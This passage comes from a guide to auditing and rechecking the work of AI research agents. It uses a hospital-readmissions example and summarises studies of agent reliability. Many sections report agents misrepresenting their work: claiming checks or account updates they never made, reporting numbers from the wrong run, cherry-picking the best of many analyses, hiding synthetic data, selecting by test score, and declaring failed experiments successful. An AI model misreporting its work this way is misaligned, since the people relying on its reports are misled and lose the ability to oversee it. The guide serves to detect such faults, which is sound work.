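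Nobody appears to have tested the second rule in a controlled comparison. The evidence for it is that requests for a derivation fixed Schwartz's central formula and exposed the 0.27 patch. In another part of his project, the agent had asserted without justification how one quantity depended on another, and it found the error when he told it to start from scratch.

The studies of leading prompts support the third rule, but the pressure in those studies came in the first request, so we can only infer that it has the same effect in a later correction. The rule also seems to conflict with the finding about alternatives, but an expert can follow both by discussing methods without revealing the result they expect. Nguyen, for example, told the agent which physical effect it had left out but not what the curves should look like. An expert can also list several possible explanations without indicating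 a favourite.

Suppose the readmissions agent has blamed early discharge because the average stay fell in the same months that readmissions rose. If the director replied, "I doubt it's early discharge, look again," she would reveal her opinion without giving the agent anything specific to check. The agent might then drop its conclusion even if it was correct. She could write this instead.

> You infer early discharge from the fall in the average stay. That doesn't follow, because the average could also fall if the hospital recorded more one-day visits or admitted a different mix of patients. Use individual records to check whether the patients who went home sooner are the ones who came back, and show each step. Keep your conclusion if the records support it. If they don't, list and correct every figure and sentence that depends on it.

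Nobody has tested this wording either, and even a well-aimed correction can fail. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that when models still had a problem wrong after ten rounds of feedback, the main reason was usually their failure to incorporate the feedback, not its quality. An agent's claim that it has made a change is also weak evidence that it did. In a customer-service test by Basta and colleagues, one small model responded to 20 percent of valid requests by telling users it had updated their account when it had done nothing. The director should therefore rerun the check that exposed the problem and look at the new figures before she lets the agent continue.

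## Checking the final report against the record

Once an analysis is finished and corrected, the agent still has to write it up, and the report may not match the work. In the readmissions report, the agent might do any of the following:

- Write that it compared its ward totals with the hospital's published figures, though it never opened them.
- Leave out a regression that found no effect of early discharge.
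- Try eight ways of adjusting for illness and present the one with the largest effect as if it were the only one.
- Write that early discharge raised readmissions across the hospital, though it analysed only the surgical wards.

Picking the best of many runs can make a false finding much more likely. Suppose early discharge has no effect, but each analysis has a 5 percent chance of finding one by luck. The chance that at least one of 20 independent analyses finds an effect is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Analyses of the same patients aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. But someone who reads about only one analysis will assume the chance was 5 percent.

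### How often reports misstate the work

In the test with 15 open research problems, Lee, Kim and colleagues also checked whether each of the 135 papers was an honest account of the work, and 114 failed. In 90 papers, the text didn't match the code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed on none.

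Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reviewed the verdicts and found that many of the failures were small mismatches. One agent reported 400 rounds of training when its logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repetitions when it had run nine. Outright cheating, such as typing a result into the code and presenting it as a calculation, was very rare.

When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade a sample of 30 papers, it passed 12, twice as many as the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed. Both judges rated OpenAI's agents highest. The comparison between developers therefore seems fairly reliable, but the failure rate depends on which model is judging.

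Other tests found big differences between agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that 77 percent of Kimi Code's papers didn't match the agent's files, compared with 31 percent for Claude Code and 5 percent for Codex. Some of Kimi Code's papers included results for comparison methods it had never run. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the results had passed verification. Its claims matched the verification results only when the software required verification before the agent could continue.

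But agents don't always misreport their results. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read all the code and raw model calls behind two papers by agents and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative findings instead.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 reported results in these papers by hand and found no proper support for 53. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six were not in the files, though the agent may have calculated some of them without saving them. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way, rather than missing from the files.

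For example, agents reported a standard deviation as an average error, one run's result as the average of three, and the old method's score as the new method's. One agent wrote that its quantum method needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

Searching the files for a number from the report is a poor check, because it accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. An auditor has to find out which run produced each number.

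Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to try to answer this. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the result files. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if the words match well enough and the original scores higher than all the others. One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and the program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so it certified the number. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program didn't certify it.

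Human checkers agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications. However, the program certified only about a third of the sound numbers, and most of the numbers it left uncertified were also sound. An uncertified number is therefore worth checking, but it isn't evidence of misconduct. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same evidence, accepted nearly all the sound numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. In a test on numbers the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both the program and Claude accepted were sound.

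### The Carnegie Mellon study

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe an evaluation called InnovationEval, in which agents trained nearly identical models many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University designed tests to expose this fault and three others in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine learning project from an idea to a finished paper. Both ran on models that newer ones have since replaced. The task was to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The researchers invented the task so that the models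 couldn't have seen it in training.

The first trap tested whether systems would choose easy datasets. Each system had to pick 4 of 20 datasets, which had coded names and were listed in random order. The AI Scientist v2 took 18 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when the list omitted the best existing score for each dataset, and 47 percent when the list included it. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty, but it chose the first four datasets on the list in 82 percent of 945 selections.

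To detect data leakage, which here means training on the test answers, Luo and colleagues made 20 or 30 percent of the test answers wrong. A method without leakage could then score only about 80 or 70 percent, so a much higher score would suggest leakage. The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97 and 100 percent in 4 of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used only part of the data or generated its own, without looking at the test answers, and its papers sometimes didn't mention the change in data. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and didn't disclose it in either.

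To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid scores to report, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. They added errors that made one score look worse, to see whether the systems would report only the better one. Agent Laboratory instead followed the order of the instructions. When the shape score came first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that score was worse. The AI Scientist v2 reported both scores in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, often substituting a measure of its own. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

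The last trap tested whether the systems select results after seeing the test scores. Good practice is to choose a method by its training and validation results and use the test data once, at the end. The researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and had each system choose again. A sound system would have made the same choices.

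| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This is strong evidence that test scores influenced the choice, especially in The AI Scientist v2. It doesn't measure how much the finished papers exaggerated as a result.

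Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The researchers planted the rarer faults themselves.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy test data | 57.5% | 72.5% |
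| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The reviewer did no better than guessing when it had only the paper. With the logs and code, it caught 78 percent of the faults but also flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. If only 10 of 100 projects had a fault, it would flag about 8 of the faulty projects and 27 of the sound ones, so a person would still have to check each flag.

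In May 2026, the journal *Science* reported that AI research agents had made up data, after Shah spoke at a conference on research integrity in Vancouver. This appears to be the same study, not a test of later systems, because a Chinese translation of the article, 科技导报's *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (2026), names the same two systems and says that the team posted its findings in December 2025. The "made-up data" are presumably the synthetic datasets that the systems generated without disclosing it. The study's findings are also distorted in the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, where Kasirzadeh answers yes to the question of whether the systems peek at test data. The paper reports that neither did.

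### Declaring success too soon

An agent can also mistake a failed experiment for a success. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* describes an attempt to write four machine learning papers with as little human help as possible. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code wrote the programs and the papers. Three of the four ideas failed during implementation or evaluation.

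The fourth was to detect attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules by measuring how much its answers vary. When the method didn't work, the system investigated and found that well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, so their answers vary too little for the method to flag the attempt. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required the main author to be an AI, accepted the paper as a borderline case. It accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions in total.

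The researchers describe a tendency they call overexcitement. The agents reported "successful hypothesis validation" when their output was meaningless, such as a prediction error of exactly zero or placeholder values in place of real rewards. (An error of zero often means that a program has compared the data with itself.) In another case, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though the baseline method was performing 95 percent below its established level, which made any comparison worthless. Drafts included phrases such as "first ever comprehensive assessment" even when the results were statistically invalid.

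The researchers suspect that training rewards models more for being agreeable than for being sceptical, but they didn't test this. They observed four projects and didn't measure how often each fault occurred. They also toned down some claims in the accepted paper themselves, so its cautious wording wasn't entirely the agents' work. They advise judging results from raw data and logs instead of a model's interpretation of them.

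### The astrophysics audit

An agent's audit of other people's work needs the same scrutiny. In November 2026, a widely shared post on X announced that a project using Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in published astrophysics papers. According to the post, the project had indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and done more thorough checks on thousands, and most of the errors were still uncorrected.

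*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the project's website, which belongs to Casey Handmer, gives more modest numbers. The project screened 50,269 papers for problems such as retractions, shared text and leftover chatbot phrases, and found very little. It examined only 659 papers in detail (the 200 most cited and 459 that it added later), equal to about 1.3 percent of the number screened. All 872 "major errors" came from those 659 papers.

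Durrett is a computer scientist, but his colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the findings. The first on the list concerned a 2015 paper that used simulations to study how a galaxy's mass relates to its heavy-element content. According to the audit, the simulations matched observations only because the paper mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so he didn't consider it an error. He also found the audit's corrected claim barely readable. It relied too much on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because each one has known uncertainties.

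Torrey also looked at the fourth finding, that a 2018 method for simulating supernovae doesn't conserve momentum exactly, although its authors had claimed it does. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own.

He may well be right, and the project doesn't appear to have replied publicly. But "a few" findings are probably less than 1 percent of the total, and Torrey chose papers he already knew, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the other findings are wrong. A random sample would be much more informative. If specialists checked 30 findings chosen at random and rejected 12, the estimated error rate would be 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 23 to 59 percent.

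Checking every finding before announcing it is better still. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his own field. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in his own 2023 proof, which he had long had doubts about. Five cases are very few, and mathematical errors are easier to settle than a dispute over whether a simulation "matches" observations.

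AI auditors are also getting better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best models caught about 30 percent of the errors in a test on policy research in early 2025 and 99 percent by July 2026. That figure is for papers with a single error, and it doesn't measure how many of a model's accusations are false, which is the issue in the astrophysics dispute.

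### An audit procedure

An expert can check an agent's report in five steps.

1. List the claims. Include the numbers, the checks that the agent reports having done, and any statement about causes or about whom the result applies to. Start with the claims that matter most for the decision, then add a random sample of the rest.
2. Trace each claim to a file or output. For a number, find the run that produced it and confirm the data, method and settings. For a check, find the tool call that carried it out. The agent's own notes don't count as evidence.
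3. Rerun the decisive calculation from the original data in a new session. This will expose a number that the agent typed in or altered. It won't expose a bad method, which may take a rerun with altered data.
4. Search the trace for discarded results. Count how many times the agent ran the main analysis, and open any result files that the report leaves out. Searching for words such as "failed", "instead", "subset" and "synthetic" can help. The report needn't mention a typing error that the agent fixed, but it should mention a completed analysis that gave a different answer.
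5. Compare the scope of the claim with the data. Check which patients, dates and conditions the analysis covered, and whether its design can support a claim about causes.

The first step needs a random sample because there are too many numbers to trace them all. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran through their program averaged 147 numbers each, not counting whole numbers. Checking only the headline results could also mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's honesty checks, which cover only a few numbers in each paper, but the program certified 14 percent of Opus 5.5's numbers and 63 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 was more careful with its main results than with the rest. If a fifth of the numbers in a report are wrong, a random sample of ten has an 89 percent chance of including at least one wrong number.

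A report that looks right isn't a reason to skip these steps, as the false uncertainty plot in Schwartz's physics project showed.

Suppose the readmissions report contains this sentence: "After adjustment for patient risk, earlier discharge caused two of the three percentage points by which readmissions rose across the hospital." The medical director splits it into four claims: readmissions rose by three percentage points, the analysis adjusted for patient risk, earlier discharge caused two of the three points, and the rise occurred across the hospital.

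She finds the two yearly rates, 12 and 15 percent, in the results file, so the three-point rise is correct. The two-point effect is also in the agent's files, but it comes from a model that adjusted only for age. A different run, which adjusted for diagnoses and laboratory results, gave an effect of 0.9 points. She has a colleague rerun that model from the original tables, and it gives 0.9 again.

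The trace shows that the agent tried six models, which gave effects between 0.4 and 2.0 points, and reported the largest. The row counts show that the better model covers 5,200 of the hospital's 13,000 discharges, because only the surgical wards had complete laboratory results. The model also compares patients whose doctors chose when to send them home, so it can't show on its own that earlier discharge caused the difference. She replaces the sentence with this one.

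> In the surgical wards, earlier discharge was associated with a 0.9 percentage point rise in readmissions after adjustment for diagnoses and laboratory results. The six models we tried gave estimates from 0.4 to 2.0 points. We could not make the full adjustment for the other wards.

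## Repeating and challenging the analysis

An audit follows one run from the report back to the data. It doesn't show what the agent would have concluded if it had made slightly different but equally reasonable choices. An expert has to rerun the analysis to find that out.

### What a second run can show

Suppose an agent blames early discharge in 70 percent of its runs and a change in record-keeping in the other 30 percent. The trace of any single run may look sound, but two runs will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and five runs will include at least one disagreement 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵). A disagreement shows that something other than the data helped to decide the answer, though not which answer is right. The expert can then compare the programs from two disagreeing runs to find the choice that caused it.

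Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because an agent can make the same mistake every time. In the eye study, all six runs in two of the set-ups dropped the same 184 eyes. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* reports that Codex's accuracy was between 58 and 65 percent in each of three runs, so an agent can perform steadily and still get more than a third of its answers wrong. These are averages, so Codex may have failed different tasks each time. The pass^k measure counts how often an agent is right in every run, but an expert who doesn't know the answer can see only how often the runs agree.

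Averaging many runs doesn't remove errors that the runs share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that require a rough estimate of a quantity. Within a single run of the experiment, a model's repeated answers to a question varied almost independently around their average, though changing the prompt could shift all of a run's answers together. But the average errors on each question were similar across models, with a correlation of about 0.65 on the measures least affected by extreme values. Suppose estimates of the effect of early discharge are one percentage point too high on average, with random noise of one point. Averaging 25 runs reduces the noise to 0.2 points but leaves the one-point error unchanged.

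### Two sanity checks

An expert can learn more by changing something between runs. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) introduces two checks for agents that answer yes-or-no questions about a dataset. The procedure has four steps.

1. Ask the agent for a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).
2. Make a change that shouldn't affect the answer. The five changes are adding irrelevant columns, replacing column names with generic labels, shuffling the column names, opening the question with a claim that the answer is yes, and opening it with a claim that the answer is no. Run the agent 20 times with each change, for 100 runs in total.
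3. Shuffle the values within every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. Make the same five changes and run the agent another 100 times.
4. Compare the two sets of scores.

A sound analysis should give much the same answer under all five changes, and it should find no relationship in the shuffled data.

The Yes check tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. It draws 10,000 random samples from the 100 scores, with repeats allowed, and the conclusion passes if fewer than 5 percent of the samples have an average of 50 or less. The Overlap check draws one smooth curve for the scores on the real data and another for the scores on the shuffled data, then measures the area that lies under both:

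OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

An overlap of 0 means the agent responded completely differently to real data than to noise, and 1 means it responded identically to both. Rewolinski and colleagues counted an overlap below 0.2 as a pass. An agent that answered yes to everything would pass the Yes check but fail the Overlap check.

Shuffling the column names is a debatable test, since it could mislead a careful human too. But the type of change accounted for only about 2.5 percent of the variation in scores. Nearly all the variation was between runs with the same change, so repeating the analysis without any changes would probably have revealed most of the instability.

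Rewolinski and colleagues tested the checks on data with a signal of known strength. For each dataset, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the outcome from the other columns, then replaced the outcome with the prediction plus random noise. For the signal to explain a share p of the variation, the noise must have (1 − p)/p times the signal's variance, which is nine times at 10 percent. They tried shares of 0, 1 and 10 percent. With no signal, every dataset failed both checks. As the signal grew, the scores generally rose and the overlap fell. In two datasets the scores correctly went down instead, because the question was about one direction and the signal ran in the other.

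They then applied the checks to 11 real datasets, using GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer models have replaced. The table shows five of the results.

| Question | Average score, real data | Average score, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher student ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | Both |
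| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do people take fewer precautions for hurricanes with feminine names? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 21 | 25 | 0.68 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks. For each of the other six, at least one run gave a yes that the data did not support well. In five of those six, the agent's average score was on the "no" side, so the danger is that an expert runs the agent once and happens to get a yes. Only the question about schools had an average that leaned towards yes and still failed a check.

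A question can also pass on a weak yes. The mortgage question passed with an average of 53.5 because 100 runs are enough to detect a slight lean towards yes. With the same spread of scores but only 25 runs, it would have failed. For eight of the datasets, five to ten runs nearly always gave the same result as all 100, but the mortgage result wasn't stable until about 100 runs.

The agent sometimes gave a strong yes even on shuffled data. In some of these runs, it misunderstood statistical significance. In others, it tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value.

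Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is would take much less work than rerunning the analysis, but the agent's estimates were poor. A fresh copy of the agent read each analysis and its code, then estimated how many of 100 reasonable reruns would produce a higher score. The estimates had a correlation with the actual share of 0.34 for real data and 0.18 for shuffled data. Most of them fell between 30 and 70, whatever the true figure.

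For the readmissions analysis, shuffling every column would produce absurd records, such as newborns with hip replacements, and the agent might notice. The medical director could instead shuffle only the lengths of stay among patients discharged in the same year. A sound analysis of that copy should find no effect of early discharge. If the agent still attributes two points of the rise to early discharge, its conclusion didn't come from the lengths of stay. Both checks can still miss a mistaken cause. If patients who go home early also tend to live alone, and living alone leads to their readmission, the association with early discharge is real but not causal.

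### Many runs on one question

Two studies ran agents many times on the same data to see how much their conclusions varied. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three datasets. The questions were whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views more closely tied to their ideology. Each prompt specified the quantity to estimate but left the data cleaning, choice of variables and statistical model to the agent.

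They also framed the task with five different prompts. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. A fourth told the agent to search for the most favourable analysis it could defend. The fifth added that the agent must succeed by any means and must not mention this in its report.

Across 4,946 runs, the conclusions differed widely, even among analyses that passed a methods check. Estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. Compared with the sceptical prompt, the most aggressive prompt raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for the programmers. Most of that gap came from explicit instructions to search for support. Telling the agent that the hypothesis was probably true or probably false made only a modest difference, so a director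 who mentions her suspicion in passing probably won't sway the result much.

The spread of estimates also depends on how much of the method the briefing specifies. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied the referees, the estimates clustered around that team's result. A precise briefing therefore makes the results of repeated runs more similar, even if the method it prescribes is wrong.

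Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, examined an agent's estimates separately from the conclusion it draws from them. They asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had studied with the same data. Claude Code and Codex each did the full analysis 20 times with a neutral prompt. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. For most outcomes, the agents' estimates were distributed similarly to the humans', and most were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

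The researchers then repeated the runs with an instruction to try defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs that declared support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to select support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
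| Codex, told to select support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code reversed its verdict even though its estimates barely changed. Simply telling the agents that they believed in the hypothesis had no clear effect on their estimates or verdicts. The test covered only one question and two agents, and only one agent reversed its verdict. Still, an expert who compared only the numbers from the two sets of runs would have missed the problem. Reading only the conclusions would have led the expert to think the data were different.

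Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as at least four of six effects being negative and significant. Under the other prompt, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support. But judging from the paper's totals, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must also have declared support, while none of the 11 did under the neutral prompt. A rule that the agent writes for itself therefore gives little protection. One run, for instance, counted how many effects were in the predicted direction, whether or not they were significant.

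The expert should write the rule before seeing any results, and apply it personally. For the readmissions analysis, it might be this.

> Conclude that early discharge contributed to the rise only if the model that adjusts for diagnoses and laboratory results gives an effect of at least 0.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval above zero. Otherwise, write that the data do not establish that it did.

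These results seem to conflict with Allen and Peterson's hospital merger study, in which better models changed their estimates to suit the user. The difference may be because the agents here reported dozens of estimates per run, and a full set is harder to adjust to suit the user than a single main estimate. An expert who repeats an analysis should therefore collect all the estimates from each run.

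### Checking with a second model

Another option is to have a different model check the work. If three checkers each miss 30 percent of errors and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 2.7 percent (0.3³). But if half of each checker's misses are shared by all three, together they will miss at least 15 percent. Adding more checkers that also miss those shared errors can't bring the rate below 15 percent.

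Measurements suggest that the overlap is large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k models are worth:

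k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. The majority vote was correct on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes, between 2.0 and 2.5, on three other sets of questions.

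How often models make the same mistakes depends on the task. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) had models sort texts into categories. Of the texts that at least one model in a pair got wrong, 52 percent were wrong for both models in one dataset and 63 percent in another. If the errors had been unrelated, the figure for the first dataset would have been about 13 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models got the same 5.2 percent of questions wrong in a mathematics test, but at least one model correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. None of these tasks is a review of a data analysis,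 so the figures can't predict how many mistakes a second model will miss in the readmissions report. But it would be a bad assumption that the models' errors are independent, given these figures and the physics project in which three models missed the same terms.

People often choose a checker from a different developer in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to test this advice. If two checkers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is:

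p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 30 percent of false claims. If the correlation between them is 0.36, both will accept 16.6 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5 percent. Replacing one checker with a model that accepts only 10 percent of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to about 8 percent. In this example, making one checker more accurate helps much more than making the pair more diverse.

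The correlations in this example come from a study by Gorbett and colleagues, which tested 15 open models using both their written answers and judgments read from their internal activity. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, which may behave differently.

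Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no answer key. The expert asks the checker separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "the rise was larger on the surgical wards" and "the rise was not larger on the surgical wards". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The test catches only contradictions, so it misses a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

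A second model can still be a useful filter. In *The Monday Morning Agent*, Ismay and Smith (2026) had one agent test a common claim about football and another review its evidence and wording. The reviewer caught errors that changed the meaning of a result even though the counts were correct. Bertran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the full record of every run. It rejected about 22 percent of the runs with the three milder prompts and more than half of the runs with the two prompts that encouraged the agent to look for support. This filtering reduced the effect of the prompts but did not remove it.

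However, the same reviewer didn't reliably catch a much simpler mistake. In less than 1 percent of runs, the agent misread the direction of its own result, for example by reporting that the hypothesis was supported when the effect ran the other way. Ordinary code is a better checker than another model when arithmetic can settle the question, and the researchers fixed these errors with a few lines that compared the sign of each estimate with the hypothesis.

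### Trying to break the claim

All these checks come after the agent has reached a conclusion. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that trying to refute a claim should be part of the analysis itself. Under their proposal, a result isn't complete until it comes with the best attempt to prove it wrong.

Their main reason is a difference between software and science. A coding agent runs its program against tests, and each failure rules out a wrong version. An agent that analyses existing records can keep trying new exclusions and models, but each attempt may add a plausible explanation without ruling any out. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Fa and Culjak hold that a claim's standing depends on surviving tests that could have refuted it.

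They also argue that researchers have less excuse for not trying to refute their own findings if an agent can do the work quickly. Researchers have always known that they should make the attempt, but it took time that they could spend writing the paper. An agent that can produce an analysis in almost no time can attempt a refutation just as quickly.

In a demonstration of how easily agents can support opposite claims, two copies of Codex analysed the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. The first reported that each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point scale (95 percent confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second reported practically no change.

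The results conflict less than they appear to. On the same scale, the second agent's interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect that small. Much of the difference also came from the prompts. The first agent was instructed to use the survey's weights and adjust for income, education, smoking and other factors, while the second was instructed to ignore the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex. An expert who received only one of the reports would still have had no other analysis to compare it with.

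People are likely to object first that these checks take too much money and time. Running an agent may be cheap, but Rewolinski and colleagues used 200 runs per dataset for their checks and acknowledge that the expense could discourage casual use. The demand on experts' time is probably the bigger problem. If a critic agent raises 20 objections and the director needs 15 minutes to judge each one, she will spend five hours on them. She can reduce this time by asking for only the three tests most likely to overturn the conclusion.

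A more serious worry is that the agent will challenge its analysis only for show. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that agents now run significance tests routinely, but nothing checks whether the test is appropriate or has enough data to detect a problem. In the immigration study, the agents produced clusters of up to 18 identical models, mostly by repeating robustness checks on a single preferred analysis. A report could present such a cluster as 18 separate challenges that the analysis survived.

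Passing a weak test is very little evidence that a claim is true, because a false claim would probably pass too. An expert can check how strong the critic's tests are by planting a fault and seeing whether the critic detects it. For example, the director could delete one ward from a copy of the data.

Asking a model for harsh criticism can make it abandon a correct finding, as happened in Balani and Panda's study. The instruction should instead name a test and the result that would count against the claim, and leave the expert to decide whether the claim holds.

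Fa and Culjak didn't measure whether their standard makes conclusions more accurate, but they cite POPPER, a 2025 system that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis. They report that it performed about as well as bioinformaticians with PhD-level training in much less time. POPPER only reanalyses existing data, however, which they argue isn't enough. Reanalysing the hospital's records can't fully separate the effect of early discharge from doctors' reasons for sending patients home. That would take an experiment, such as one that randomly chooses which of the patients who are ready to leave stay one more day.

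### Choosing a check

The right check depends first on the mistake the expert is worried about.

| Possible mistake | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on an arbitrary choice | Five or more fresh runs with a neutral prompt, comparing every estimate | An error that all the runs share |
| The agent relied on prior belief or found a pattern in noise | Runs on a copy with the key column shuffled | A real association that isn't causal |
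| The agent gave the answer the user wanted | Runs with the opposite suggestion, and a decision rule written by the expert | A bias that doesn't depend on the prompt |
| The report contradicts its own numbers | Code that compares them | A wrong number that matches everywhere |
| The method or wording is wrong | The most accurate second model available, with the data, code and trace | Errors that both models make |
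| The agent overlooked another explanation | A test chosen by the expert that could refute the claim | Explanations that nobody thought of |
| An association isn't causal | An experiment or new data | Effects in patients unlike those in the experiment |

How many of these checks are worth doing depends on the stakes. If the director only wants to know which ward to look at first, one fresh run is probably enough, because a mistake would waste an afternoon. Before she presents the finding to the hospital's board, she should add four more neutral runs, five with the lengths of stay shuffled, and a review by a second model. If the runs disagree, she needs more of them, as with the mortgage question.

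If the hospital plans to keep thousands of patients in hospital longer, a statistician should also repeat the decisive calculation from the original tables, without seeing the agent's code, in case every model made the same error. The hospital could then start with a randomised trial on a few wards, since extra days take up beds and carry their own risks.

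## When the expert defers to the agent

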